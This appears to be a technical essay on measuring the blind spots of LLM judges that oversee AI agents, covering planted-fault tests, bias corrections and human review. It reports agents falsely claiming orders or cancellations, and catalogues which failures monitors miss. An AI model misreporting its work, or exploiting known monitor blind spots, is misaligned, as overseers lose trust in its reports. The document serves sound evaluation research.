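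All of this assumes that the judge catches real failures as often as it catches probes. But the probes might skip the identity check, while the real agent asks for a postcode and then pays before the customer answers. The judge might then catch every probe but only half of the real failures. In that case the correct bound would be 0.6%, and the shop couldn't tell from its 30 results.

### Correcting the count, and the case of a silent gate

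When the judge flags some transcripts, the shop can estimate the true failure rate instead of just bounding it. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. Let a be the share of outputs flagged and c the specificity. Flags come from failures that the judge catches and from correct outputs that it flags by mistake:

a = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

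p = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The evaluator in the first section's table flagged 4.9% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.98. The formula gives 0.029/0.58 = 5%, which is the true rate. The correction breaks down in a blind spot because the denominator, the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, is zero or negative there.

Zhang and colleagues apply the formula to the ordering agent's gate, which flagged nothing. With a = 0, the numerator can't be positive, so the corrected estimate is zero or less, even though human review confirmed 23 defects. They conclude that someone given a 0% rate "cannot bound the true rate at all without independent (human) data".

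This is right about their gate but too strong as a general rule, because an estimate of zero can still have an upper bound. If a developer knew that a gate's sensitivity was 0.2, then 100 clean verdicts would put prevalence below 15%, which is a weak bound but rules out an agent that fails half the time. The ordering agent's gate caught 0 of 23 defects, from which Zhang and colleagues conclude that its sensitivity is at most 13%. Its sensitivity could still be zero, so the bound on prevalence, 3/(ns), has no upper limit.

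The claim therefore holds unless someone has shown that the sensitivity is positive. It depends mainly on the qualification "without independent (human) data", because people learn a gate's sensitivity from independent data, though this could come from logs or probes as well as human review. Zhang and colleagues omit the qualification from their abstract, which makes the result sound more general than it is.

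They show how large the correction can be when a gate does flag something. If a gate flags 10% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 0.2, the true failure rate is 50% with perfect specificity, or 33% with 95% specificity. They present these figures as rough illustrations because they hadn't measured specificity and their sensitivity estimate counts recurring patterns of failure rather than individual conversations.

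### What corrections for noisy judges assume

The Rogan-Gladen formula treats sensitivity and specificity as known, but developers have to estimate them from a labelled sample. Lee and colleagues keep the formula and add a confidence interval that allows for random error in both the judged data and the labelled sample. In simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labelled ones, their intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

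The method assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled sample as on the real data, but the share of failures can differ. A developer can therefore include many failures in the labelled sample even when they are rare in the real data.

The interval is also sensible when the judge reports no failures. Suppose the shop's judge passes all 1,000 transcripts, and the shop then tests it on 30 labelled failures and 100 labelled correct transcripts. If the judge classifies all 130 correctly, the formula of Lee and colleagues puts the agent's failure rate between 0 and 1.1%. If it passes all 130, and so misses all 30 failures, the formula gives a range of 0 to 100%. The 1.1% bound is looser than the 0.42% calculated from probes, mostly because the formula estimates the false-alarm rate from only the 100 labelled correct transcripts, even though the judge's 1,000 passes already show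 that false alarms are rare.

Lee and colleagues' rule for allocating labels is less suited to a judge that reports no failures. The rule assumes that the judge is accurate on both correct and failed transcripts, and it assigns fewer labels to failures as the pass rate rises. At a pass rate of 100%, nearly all labels would go to correct transcripts, so the shop would learn little about the judge's sensitivity beyond what it got from a small pilot sample. Lee and colleagues suggest including about ten failures in that sample.

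*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan-Gladen formula with *prediction-powered inference*, which measures the judge's average error on a labelled sample and subtracts it from the judge's overall score. The paper uses human votes on answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with a random 10% of the votes (between 40 and 50 per pair of models) as the labelled sample. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Rogan-Gladen formula gave 90% intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless. Refined versions of prediction-powered inference gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide that still contained the true value about as often as they should.

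These narrower intervals require the labelled sample to be a random subset of the real data. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the failure rate in the labelled sample differs from the rate in the real data, while the Rogan-Gladen formula doesn't. A team that has labelled a random sample of its traffic should prefer the methods that Chen, Lu and colleagues recommend. A team with a set of probes, in which failures are far more common than in real traffic, needs the Rogan-Gladen approach or the bounds described earlier.

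Prediction-powered inference works even with a completely blind judge, but only because the judge then has no effect on the estimate. If the judge passes everything, its average error on the labelled sample is the share of failures in that sample. A shop that reviews 100 random transcripts by hand and finds 4 skipped checks would estimate a failure rate of 4% with or without the judge.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a target's failure rate is below a limit the developer has chosen. The test first converts this limit into a flag rate. For the evaluator in the first section's table, a limit of 5% failures corresponds to flagging 4.9% of outputs. The test then lowers this cutoff to allow for sampling error. If the evaluator's error rates came from the 1,000 outputs in that table, and it then scored 1,000 new ones, the target would pass only if the evaluator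 flagged fewer than about 3.5% of the new outputs. The labelled and newly scored outputs must both be independent random samples, and the evaluator must flag failures more often than correct outputs.

This procedure correctly certifies no target when the judge never flags anything, including the labelled failures. But if a judge catches 10 of 10 labelled failures, the formula treats its sensitivity as exactly 1 and adds no margin for error, although a judge with a sensitivity of 0.74 would do this about 5% of the time. The abstract states a guarantee for finite samples, but the theorem includes an error term that vanishes only as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare, and suggest using Clopper-Pearson bounds instead, which are exact bounds of the kind used above for 30 catches out of 30.

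A judge's estimate, even after correction with human labels, may also be less precise than one made by counting the failures among those labels. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods for seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. The human labels alone gave the more precise estimate in all seven cases, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to improving on them. On another benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to improve on the labels alone.

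### Average sensitivity and untested failure classes

The corrections above use a single sensitivity for all failures. Feng and colleagues leave separate error rates for different types of response to future work, and Chen, Lu and colleagues do the same for errors that depend on the individual case. This is a serious gap when the judge reports no failures, because an average sensitivity applies only to the mix of failures on which it was measured.

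In the first section's example of 1,000 outputs, the evaluator caught 30 of 35 invented facts and none of 15 skipped steps, an average sensitivity of 60%. Suppose the team then stops the agent from inventing facts, since those are the failures it hears about. In the next 1,000 outputs, staff find that every flag is a false alarm. Using the 60% figure, the team calculates that the failure rate is below 0.5%. But the only remaining failures are skipped steps, which the evaluator always misses, so its average sensitivity is now zero. The agent still skips a step in 1.5% of its outputs, three times the calculated maximum.

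A bound that holds for every mix of failures must use the lowest sensitivity among the failure classes. If each class has a sensitivity of at least s_min, the evaluator flags at least a share s_min of all failures, so 3/(n × s_min) is a valid bound on the total. But if nobody has tested the evaluator on one of the classes, s_min may be zero, in which case the formula gives no bound. The team can still bound the prevalence of the classes it has tested, as long as it names them.

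An evaluator's sensitivity can vary widely with the type of failure. Zhang and colleagues judged the ordering agent's evaluator to be moderately good at catching replies in the wrong language, but close to useless at catching an agent that stayed stuck in a handover to staff after the customer had said "nevermind". Performance also depends on the models being compared. In the data from Chen, Lu and colleagues, GPT-5.2's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.46 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.14 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B, where 1 is chance and 2 is perfect. With so few labels, some of that difference may be noise. Still, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) seems right to say that using one set of measured error rates for several models "requires justification", and to call for confidence intervals around those rates.

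If the judge does well on 20 failure classes out of 20, up to 14% of all classes could still be blind spots, according to the exact calculation behind the rule of three, with classes in place of transcripts. Even this limit assumes that someone picked the 20 classes at random from all the ways in which the agent can fail. In reality, the team picked the classes it thought of, and a team that forgot to put identity checks in the judge's rubric could easily forget to write probes for them.

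## Planting known failures to measure what the evaluator catches

A shop can test whether its judge detects skipped identity checks without waiting for its agent to skip one. It can insert this fault into copies of transcripts in which the agent did everything right, then count how often the judge flags the copies.

Programmers check their own tests in a similar way with *mutation testing*, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in 1978. A tool makes a small change to working code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and reruns the test suite. If all the tests still pass, they would probably miss a real bug of that kind too. The method relies on the *coupling effect*, the assumption that tests good enough to catch small, simple faults will also catch most complicated ones. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so testers have to exclude them before concluding that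 the tests are weak. To test a judge, researchers make a small change to a transcript instead of code and check whether the judge catches it.

### The planting protocol

Two recent studies used this method on judges of AI agents. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judges of a customer-support agent, and Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, extended the design to agents that work with medical records. For the refund agent, the steps would be:

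1. List the ways the agent can fail, using a source other than the judge. The shop could use its refund procedure, customer complaints and past incidents.
2. Collect correct transcripts and verify them without the judge. Ghafouri used a run only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker.
3. Copy each transcript and insert exactly one fault, such as a missing identity check. If the fault would affect what happens next, rerun that part. Mohammadi replays the agent's edited actions in a simulated support desk, so the system's later responses are genuine.
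4. Make harmless edits to some other copies, such as reordering the fields in a request. If the judge flags these, it is reacting to trivial changes.
5. Give the judge each version separately, with the prompt and settings it uses in production. *BabelJudge* (2026) instead has judges compare a correct run with a degraded copy and pick the better one. This is a different test, because a production judge never has the correct version for comparison.
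6. For each failure class, calculate how much more often the judge flags the faulty copies than their originals, with a confidence interval.

The quantity in the last step is *paired discrimination*, written Δ. If there are n pairs, and the judge flags only the faulty version in b₁₀ of them and only the original in b₀₁, then

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

Δ is the fraction of faulty copies the judge flags (its sensitivity) minus the fraction of their originals it flags (its false-alarm rate). A judge that flags every faulty copy and no originals scores 1. A judge has a blind spot for a class of failures if its true Δ for that class is zero or less.

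Suppose the shop makes 40 pairs by deleting identity checks. The judge flags both versions in 10 pairs, only the faulty version in 4, only the original in 2, and neither in 24. Its sensitivity of 35% (14 of 40) overstates what it detects, because it also flags 30% of the originals (12 of 40). Δ is only (4 − 2)/40 = 0.05, and the usual approximation for paired data gives a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.17. The judge might be blind to missing identity checks, or it might catch as many as one in six.

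To conclude that a judge is blind, the shop needs a narrow interval for Δ around zero, so it should decide beforehand how small a Δ counts as zero. Ghafouri set this margin at 0.05. The interval must also account for faulty copies that share an original, since a judge that rates the original poorly will tend to flag all of them. Ghafouri handled this by resampling whole tasks instead of individual runs.

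### High sensitivity without detection

Mohammadi's study shows why the originals are needed. Its agent follows a fixed script in which it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, refunds or escalates, and then replies. Mohammadi planted six types of fault in 50 runs each and mixed these 300 runs with 100 correct ones. Four of the types, including refunds without an eligibility check, leave the agent's final reply unchanged.

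A judge with 14 billion parameters, shown only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of those four types. But it received identical text for the faulty runs and their originals, so it couldn't have detected any of the faults, and Δ was zero for all four types. The percentages reflected how often the judge flagged correct replies. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of 50 correct escalations of certain kinds, so it seemed better at catching faults that arise only in refunds. When Mohammadi reran the judge on the same text with a newer version of the software that serves the model, its sensitivity on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%, while Δ stayed at zero.

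A smaller, 8-billion-parameter model is an even clearer example. It had access to every step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, for a sensitivity of 99% and a Δ of −0.01.

The 14-billion-parameter model did far better when Mohammadi showed it every step and told it to check each one. It then flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. The instruction contributed to this improvement, since Δ for these faults was 0.69 instead of 1 when the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply.

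Even the step-checking judge was poor at spotting invented promises, which Mohammadi planted by adding one of four false sentences to an otherwise correct reply. The judge flagged an apology that mentioned a voucher in 8 of 8 runs, but flagged the other three sentences in only 1 of 42. In one run, the reply claimed the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the transcript. The judge went through all six steps, concluded the agent had followed the procedure, and reported no fault with 92% confidence. The results come from one simulated support desk and two small models, and four sentences are too few to estimate how often judges miss false promises in general.

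### The clinical study

Ghafouri used a larger set of faults and judges. The runs came from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents look up laboratory results and order drugs, tests and referrals in a simulated health-record system. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs, 137 produced by AI agents and the rest scripted. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, covering eight types of fault, and 60 copies with harmless edits. Six open-weight models judged every original and copy under eight combinations of view and instruction, giving 32,112 verdicts.

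The study compared four views, each adding something to the one before. These are the averages across the six judges when their instructions told them to examine each step:

| What the judge sees | Δ when the fault leaves the answer unchanged | Δ when the fault changes the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
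| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

With a more general instruction, the answer-only judges flagged 56% of the correct runs and had a Δ of −0.01 on faults that leave the answer unchanged. They were close to guessing, but a team that looked only at flagged failures might have thought they were strict.

The judges could only score zero on faults that leave the answer unchanged, but they also scored zero on faults that changed it. An answer with the wrong potassium level looks much like one with the right level, and the judges had no record to compare it with. Once they could see the record system's responses, Δ for misreported values rose by 0.64.

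Adding the agent's reasoning then lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18, possibly because the judges trusted the agent's account over the record. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) describes judges making similar errors on web agents' unedited runs. In one case, a judge believed an agent had bought a box of cereal when it hadn't. So giving a judge more information doesn't always help, particularly if it comes from the system under evaluation.

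### An average that hides an empty class

Ghafouri also compared the judges with two evaluators that aren't language models. One is the benchmark's own grader, which compares answers with a key and applies rules to the orders the agent submits. The other is the stricter checker used to select the correct runs. The table gives the percentage of planted faults each evaluator caught, with the judges seeing everything and deciding by majority.

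| Fault | Runs | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 18 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| Order claimed but never placed | 60 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
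| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All faults | 416 | 91 | 71 | 87 |

The grader caught 378 of the 416 planted faults, or 91%, which is the best average in the table. It missed all 38 skipped laboratory checks and caught every other fault. Because skipped checks made up only 9% of the planted faults, missing all of them lowered the grader's average by just 9 points.

That 9% reflects how many runs contained a check that Ghafouri could delete, not how often agents skip checks in practice. If half of an agent's real failures were skipped checks and the rest were like the other planted faults, the same grader would catch only 50% of the agent's failures. The grader misses skipped checks because it looks only at the answer and the submitted orders, and deleting a lookup changes neither.

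Agents also make this mistake in unedited runs. Of the 587 such runs that the grader accepted, the rule-based checker found 9 in which the agent correctly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify that decision. That is only 1.5% of the accepted runs, but the grader alone would have detected none of them.

The table favors the grader and the checker because Ghafouri used only runs that both had accepted. Neither could raise a false alarm on the originals, whereas the judges did. On average, the judges flagged 95% of the runs with a skipped check, but their Δ for that class was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching correct runs.

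The best single judge had a Δ of 0.81, and combining all six raised it only to about 0.85 because they tended to miss the same faults. Combining the judges' majority verdict with the rule-based checker caught 97% of the planted faults. The checker missed every wrong code but caught 70% of the misreported values, which were the judges' main weakness.

Medical training didn't help either. MedGemma did worse overall than the general model of the same size, and it missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while every other judge caught all nine. The exact miss rate is uncertain with so few overdoses, but a hospital would want to know about these misses before choosing MedGemma for its name.

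### Planted errors in text and images

Researchers planted faults in chatbot answers before they planted them in agents' transcripts. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* introduced a benchmark called FBI in 2024. GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers to 500 prompts and then inserted 22 kinds of errors, including wrong facts, ignored instructions and faulty calculations. Graduate students checked the results. The final set had 1,884 answers with errors and 516 with harmless changes, mostly paraphrases. On average, the five evaluators tested missed more than half of the errors.

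When GPT-4 Turbo graded answers with a simple prompt, it left the score unchanged for 54% of the factual errors, compared with 73% when it used a detailed rubric. The paper concluded that simpler prompts worked better. But GPT-4 Turbo also changed the score for 29% of the harmless edits with the simple prompt, compared with 4% with the rubric. Subtracting these rates from the share of factual errors that changed the score leaves 17 points of detection for the simple prompt (46 − 29) and 23 for the rubric (27 − 4). After the same subtraction, the rubric is also ahead on instruction-following and reasoning, but not on long-form writing. This correction is rough because the harmless edits weren't matched to each type of error, but it casts doubt on the paper's conclusion.

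Without the harmless edits, the results for Llama 3 70B would be even more misleading. Given a correct reference answer, it awarded full marks to at most 5% of the faulty answers in any category, which made it look like the best evaluator in that setting. But it awarded full marks to only 13% of the answers with harmless changes.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) extended this method to models that judge images or text about images. Their benchmark contains over 4,000 altered outputs with 40 kinds of error, such as a book on top of a table instead of under it, or a shadow that points towards the light. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B at the highest available reasoning settings. Under some test conditions, these evaluators missed more than half of the errors. The evaluators did worse on generated images than on text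 about images, and more reasoning didn't consistently help.

These models are much more recent than GPT-4 Turbo, so the problem persists in newer evaluators. But reviewers discarded errors that were too obvious, so the miss rates apply to subtle errors and don't show that a current model would overlook half of all the mistakes an image generator makes. The most reliable method in this study was comparing two outputs side by side, whereas in FBI it was grading against a reference answer.

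### Omissions

Omissions are especially hard for a judge to catch because they leave no faulty text to flag. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies them in clinical notes that AI systems draft from recorded consultations. In three published audits that the paper cites, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes.

One study compared 293 notes missing a known fact with 202 notes containing an added or altered one, each paired with a correct version. Its eight judges used the same GPT-family model and differed in whether the prompt asked about completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it judged once or eight times.

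Fox and colleagues also use the term "paired discrimination", but on a different scale. They measure how often the judge scores the flawed note below its twin, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. For a judge that only passes or flags, this equals (1 + Δ)/2. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Asking the judges whether anything important was missing didn't solve the problem. The yes/no judges given this instruction flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete notes.

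Breaking the question into smaller ones worked better. A procedure that listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one caught 24.6% of the omissions and flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt asking the model to do the same caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both still missed most omissions, and neither could handle cases where the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

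These judges had no reasoning budget, which may have limited their performance. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a Gemini-family model, one design caught about 20% of omissions with under 4% false alarms, better than it did with the GPT-family model. But both designs did much worse on omissions than on added or altered content. Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

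### Blind spots that recur

Judges seem consistently weak at checking an agent's claims against what actually happened. The best examples are the invented promises in Mohammadi's study and the misreported values in Ghafouri's, where Δ was 0.45 even with the full transcript. Sometimes a judge notices the problem and lets it through anyway. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that passed runs as safe, and in 9 of them the judge's explanation acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. Khan and colleagues also saw evaluators describe an error without lowering the score.

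Judges also have trouble with faults that take a calculation or a lookup to detect. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) planted 553 faults in tables of research results and tested whether evaluators noticed that the tables no longer supported the papers' claims. One LLM judge caught 342 and another, which had a calculator, caught 319. A program that checked each claim as an explicit rule caught all 553 and raised no false alarms on 19 valid tables. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) planted 27 defects in medical manuscripts. Its rule-based checks caught all 27, while an LLM reviewer caught 11. Most of the reviewer's misses were in code, references and style, where reading the prose wouldn't reveal the defect.

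The perfect scores in these two studies are less impressive than they look because the authors planted the kinds of fault that their own programs check for. He and colleagues could turn only 54 of 243 published claims into rules and connect them to evidence. The results are a good reason to use code where a rule exists, but they don't show that code could replace the judge everywhere.

Judges miss skipped steps less consistently. Judges given only the answer miss all of them, as does the MedAgentBench grader. But Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught every missing eligibility check, and most of Ghafouri's judges caught the missing laboratory checks when given the full run. If a judge misses skipped steps, its users should look at what it was given and what it was told to check before concluding that the model can't detect them.

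### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

In 2014, Just and colleagues found that software tests that caught more artificial bugs also tended to catch more real ones in the programs they studied. This is encouraging for planting known failures in general, but a missing line of code is very different from a misleading sentence, and there is much less evidence that planted failures can stand in for real ones when testing LLM judges.

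Mohammadi's study includes a small direct comparison of planted and natural failures. In addition to the scripted runs, a model handled 60 support requests by itself, and rule-based checks found 13 faulty runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of these, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. The agent left a holding message in the planted cases, but in the seven natural cases the judge missed, it looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution. Thirteen runs are too few for a reliable rate, and the same model acted as both agent and judge, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

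Planted faults can also be easier to detect than real ones because of how researchers make them. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but stated the right one in its reply. A judge that could see the steps therefore had an extra clue in the mismatch, which a real agent would be unlikely to produce. The model-driven agent mentioned a refund in 20 replies, and the amount it stated always matched what it had paid.

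Real failures also occur together. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, planted either one or two faults in otherwise identical records of agents' actions, mostly simulated trades. Adding the second fault made the auditing models less likely to report the first in five of six comparisons, with a median drop of 27 percentage points across all six. Tests with single faults may therefore overestimate how often an evaluator catches each failure when an agent's mistakes lead to more mistakes.

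The objection weakens a good result much more than a bad one. If a judge doesn't notice that the shop has deleted an identity check, it is unlikely to do better when the agent hides the omission behind a reassuring message. If it notices every deletion, the shop knows only that the judge can catch obvious failures. To narrow the gap between planted and real failures, the shop can turn each real failure it finds into a new type of probe, starting with misleading resolutions like the seven that Mohammadi's judge missed. Researchers can also train a model to misbehave so that it produces its own failures, as some safety audits do.

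### When the probe writer shares the blind spot

If a language model writes the probes, it may leave out the faults that a similar judge would miss. In FBI, GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the answers and the errors, and was then one of the evaluators. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same roles in the text half of the image benchmark. People reviewed the altered outputs in both cases, but reviewing existing probes doesn't protect against missing ones.

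Making the edit with code removes part of this problem. A script can delete every identity check from a set of transcripts, and those transcripts will be correctly labelled as faulty even if every language model would pass them. Mohammadi and Ghafouri both defined their faults as specific edits, so their labels don't depend on a model recognising the fault. Somebody still has to decide which faults to plant.

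### When the answer key is wrong

A planted fault has a known label only if the edit did what its author intended. Xue found a mistake of this kind in an earlier version of the financial-agent benchmark. In one set of records, the agent's approved position in an asset exceeded a limit. To create a harder variant, Xue changed the position the agent had originally intended to take. The change broke another rule, which required the record to explain any difference between the intended and approved positions. The answer key still listed only one fault, so an auditing model that reported the unexplained difference lost marks for a correct finding.

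Xue had interpreted the lower detection rate on these records as a preference for a different reading of the same step, but withdrew it after finding the mistake. Correcting the key removed the unfair penalties, but the auditors still often failed to report the original fault. For the new benchmark, Xue wrote the rules into two separate programs and kept a record only if the full set of violations matched the key. The key can still be wrong about faults that none of the rules cover.

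On the new benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro reported both planted faults in 78 of 100 records that had two, while GLM-5 did so in 23. But the benchmark also included 100 records with no faults, and DeepSeek reported faults in 98 of them.

The originals can be wrong too. Fox and colleagues had hoped to use clinicians' notes from two public collections as their correct versions. When they compared 98 of these notes with the consultations, every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. They had to repair the notes before planting failures in them. Even then, only 71 of their 126 attempts to completely remove a fact passed review. The others failed mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Without the review, they would have blamed judges for passing notes that were still complete.

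### Metamorphic tests

When nobody can say what the correct verdict is, the shop can still check the judge with a *metamorphic test*, which needs only a known relation between two cases. The judge's score should stay the same if the shop changes the customer's name throughout a transcript, and it should fall if the shop deletes a required identity check.

He and colleagues' catalogue of tests for research claims includes both tests that require a result to hold after a change that shouldn't matter and directional tests, which require it to move a particular way as an input increases. FBI also used a directional test. Its developers manually checked only a quarter of the original answers, because even an imperfect answer should score lower once a clear error is added.

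The shop can generate thousands of these test pairs without labelling each transcript. But tests in which the verdict should stay the same have the weakness of any consistency check, so finding a blind spot takes tests that require the verdict to change. Those work best when the judge gives scores. A pass-or-fail judge might correctly fail both versions because the original already had a serious fault, and the shop then couldn't tell from the pair whether the judge had noticed the missing check.

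Metamorphic tests, like planted faults in general, cover only the failure classes that somebody has thought of. Nam and colleagues, for example, built their list from defects that had recurred in earlier projects. To find other classes, the shop needs people to read unedited transcripts.

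## Comparing the evaluator with independent human review

People who read unedited transcripts can find failures that nobody thought to plant, but to find the ones the judge missed, they have to read transcripts that it passed. Checking only the flagged transcripts is easier, since there are few of them and somebody has to act on them anyway, but it only shows how many flags were false alarms.

### Verification bias

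Doctors have the same problem with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. They usually recommend a biopsy, which settles whether a man has cancer, only if his PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out that this leaves little information about how many men below the threshold have cancer. In 1983, Begg and Greenes showed that estimates of a test's sensitivity and specificity can be seriously wrong if they leave out patients whose condition nobody verified. Statisticians call this error *verification bias*.

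Suppose a judge reads 1,000 outputs and flags 20, and staff review only those 20 and confirm that 15 are failures. The judge flagged all 15 known failures, so its sensitivity looks like 100%, but it also flagged all 5 outputs known to be correct, so its specificity looks like zero. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same distortion in medical studies that verify only positive results, with sensitivity too high and specificity too low. Only the share of flags that were right, 75%, is a sound figure here.

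Researchers often overlook this bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had the bias without their researchers recognising it. A later review of 112 studies found it in 54%.

If people review only the responses an evaluator marks as failures, their corrections can lower the measured failure rate but can't raise it. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, tested a small Brazilian-Portuguese model on 218 harmful requests. An automatic rule counted 212 of the responses as refusals. They read the other six by hand, found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real failure, and put the true rate of harmful compliance at 1 in 218. But they don't report checking the 212. If the model had apologised and then complied anyway, the rule might have counted that as a refusal,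 and nobody would have noticed.

### Sampling the outputs that passed

To estimate the judge's sensitivity, staff also have to review some of the 980 outputs that passed. Suppose they pick 200 at random and find 4 failures, a rate of 2%. At that rate the 980 contain about 19.6 failures, so

estimated sensitivity = 15 / (15 + 19.6) ≈ 43%

This is the simplest form of the correction Begg and Greenes proposed. It also raises the estimated prevalence from 1.5%, which counts only the confirmed flags, to 3.5%.

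Staff found 19 failures among the 220 outputs they reviewed, and the judge had flagged 15 of those, or 79%. Without the scaling step, this figure is much too high as an estimate of the share of all failures the judge catches, because staff reviewed every flagged output but only about a fifth of the others.

The correction also depends on how staff chose the 200. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the failure rates among positive and negative results stay unbiased if the decision to verify depends only on the test result. If staff chose to check passed transcripts that had led to complaints, they would probably find failures in more than 2% of them, and applying that rate to all 980 would overstate the number of misses.

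Reviewers should also check flagged and passed transcripts equally thoroughly. If they compare the flagged ones with the log of identity checks but only skim the ones that passed, they will overlook some of the judge's misses. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Mixing the two groups and hiding the judge's verdicts from reviewers is a simple precaution.

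Even when staff do all this correctly, the estimate is rough. Finding 4 failures in 200 is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 25% to 70%. The estimate becomes less reliable as misses become rarer. If staff had found no failures in the 200, the estimated sensitivity would be 100%. With one failure it would be 75%, and with two it would be 60%, so a single unusual transcript in the sample can change the result a lot. The simulation study that used the PSA example concluded that the standard corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, as there are when testing a fairly good judge.

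More labels would help, but the staff time required rises quickly. If one passed transcript in 1,000 contains a failure, staff would have to read about 3,000 passed transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours.

### Searching for confident mistakes

People can find failures faster if they don't search at random. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find cases that a classifier got wrong, and paid more if the classifier had been confident. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) automated part of the search. Their method sorts a model's confident predictions into groups of similar cases, has a person label a few from each group, and then has them label more from the groups where mistakes turn up.

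Both methods target confident mistakes because the more common practice of reviewing uncertain verdicts misses them. In Mohammadi's study, the judge that overlooked an invented subscription cancellation reported 92% confidence, so a team that reviewed only low-confidence passes would not have read that transcript.

A directed search finds failures but doesn't show how common they are. If people search 500 transcripts for skipped identity checks, choosing ones where they expect failures, finding 30 doesn't mean the overall failure rate is 6%. The shop can find failures and estimate their rate by splitting the passed transcripts into groups and sampling at random within each. Suppose customers complained after 80 of the 980 passed conversations. Staff read all 80 and find 12 failures, then read a random 120 of the other 900 and find 1. That one failure scales up to 7.5 across the 900, giving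 an estimated total of 19.5 missed failures, almost the same as the earlier estimate from the same number of reviews. The new estimate is only slightly more precise, because much of it depends on one failure in 120, but the shop now has 13 missed failures to study instead of 4.

Some of these may belong to classes nobody had listed, which the shop can then add to its probes.

### What reviewers found behind a silent gate

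Zhang and colleagues compared automated evaluation with human review in three batches of test conversations with the coffee brand's ordering agent. In the second batch, described earlier, the gate flagged none of 100 conversations, while human review confirmed 23 defects. In the first batch, reviewers identified 9 recurring failure patterns, and the automated evaluation had captured 2 of them (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). The "one in five" in the paper's title reflects this result and a pooled estimate of about 18%. Zhang and colleagues treat the pooled estimate as a rough guide because the batches counted different things.

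The third batch produced 147 suspected problems. A second review tried to refute each one, confirming 85 and rejecting 22. The confirmed problems included 14 new patterns, several of which were old faults that had returned after developers fixed them. Zhang and colleagues call this "human-in-the-loop" review but describe the verifier as "prompted" to refute findings, so language models may have done some of the work. That would make this batch weaker evidence about what people can find.

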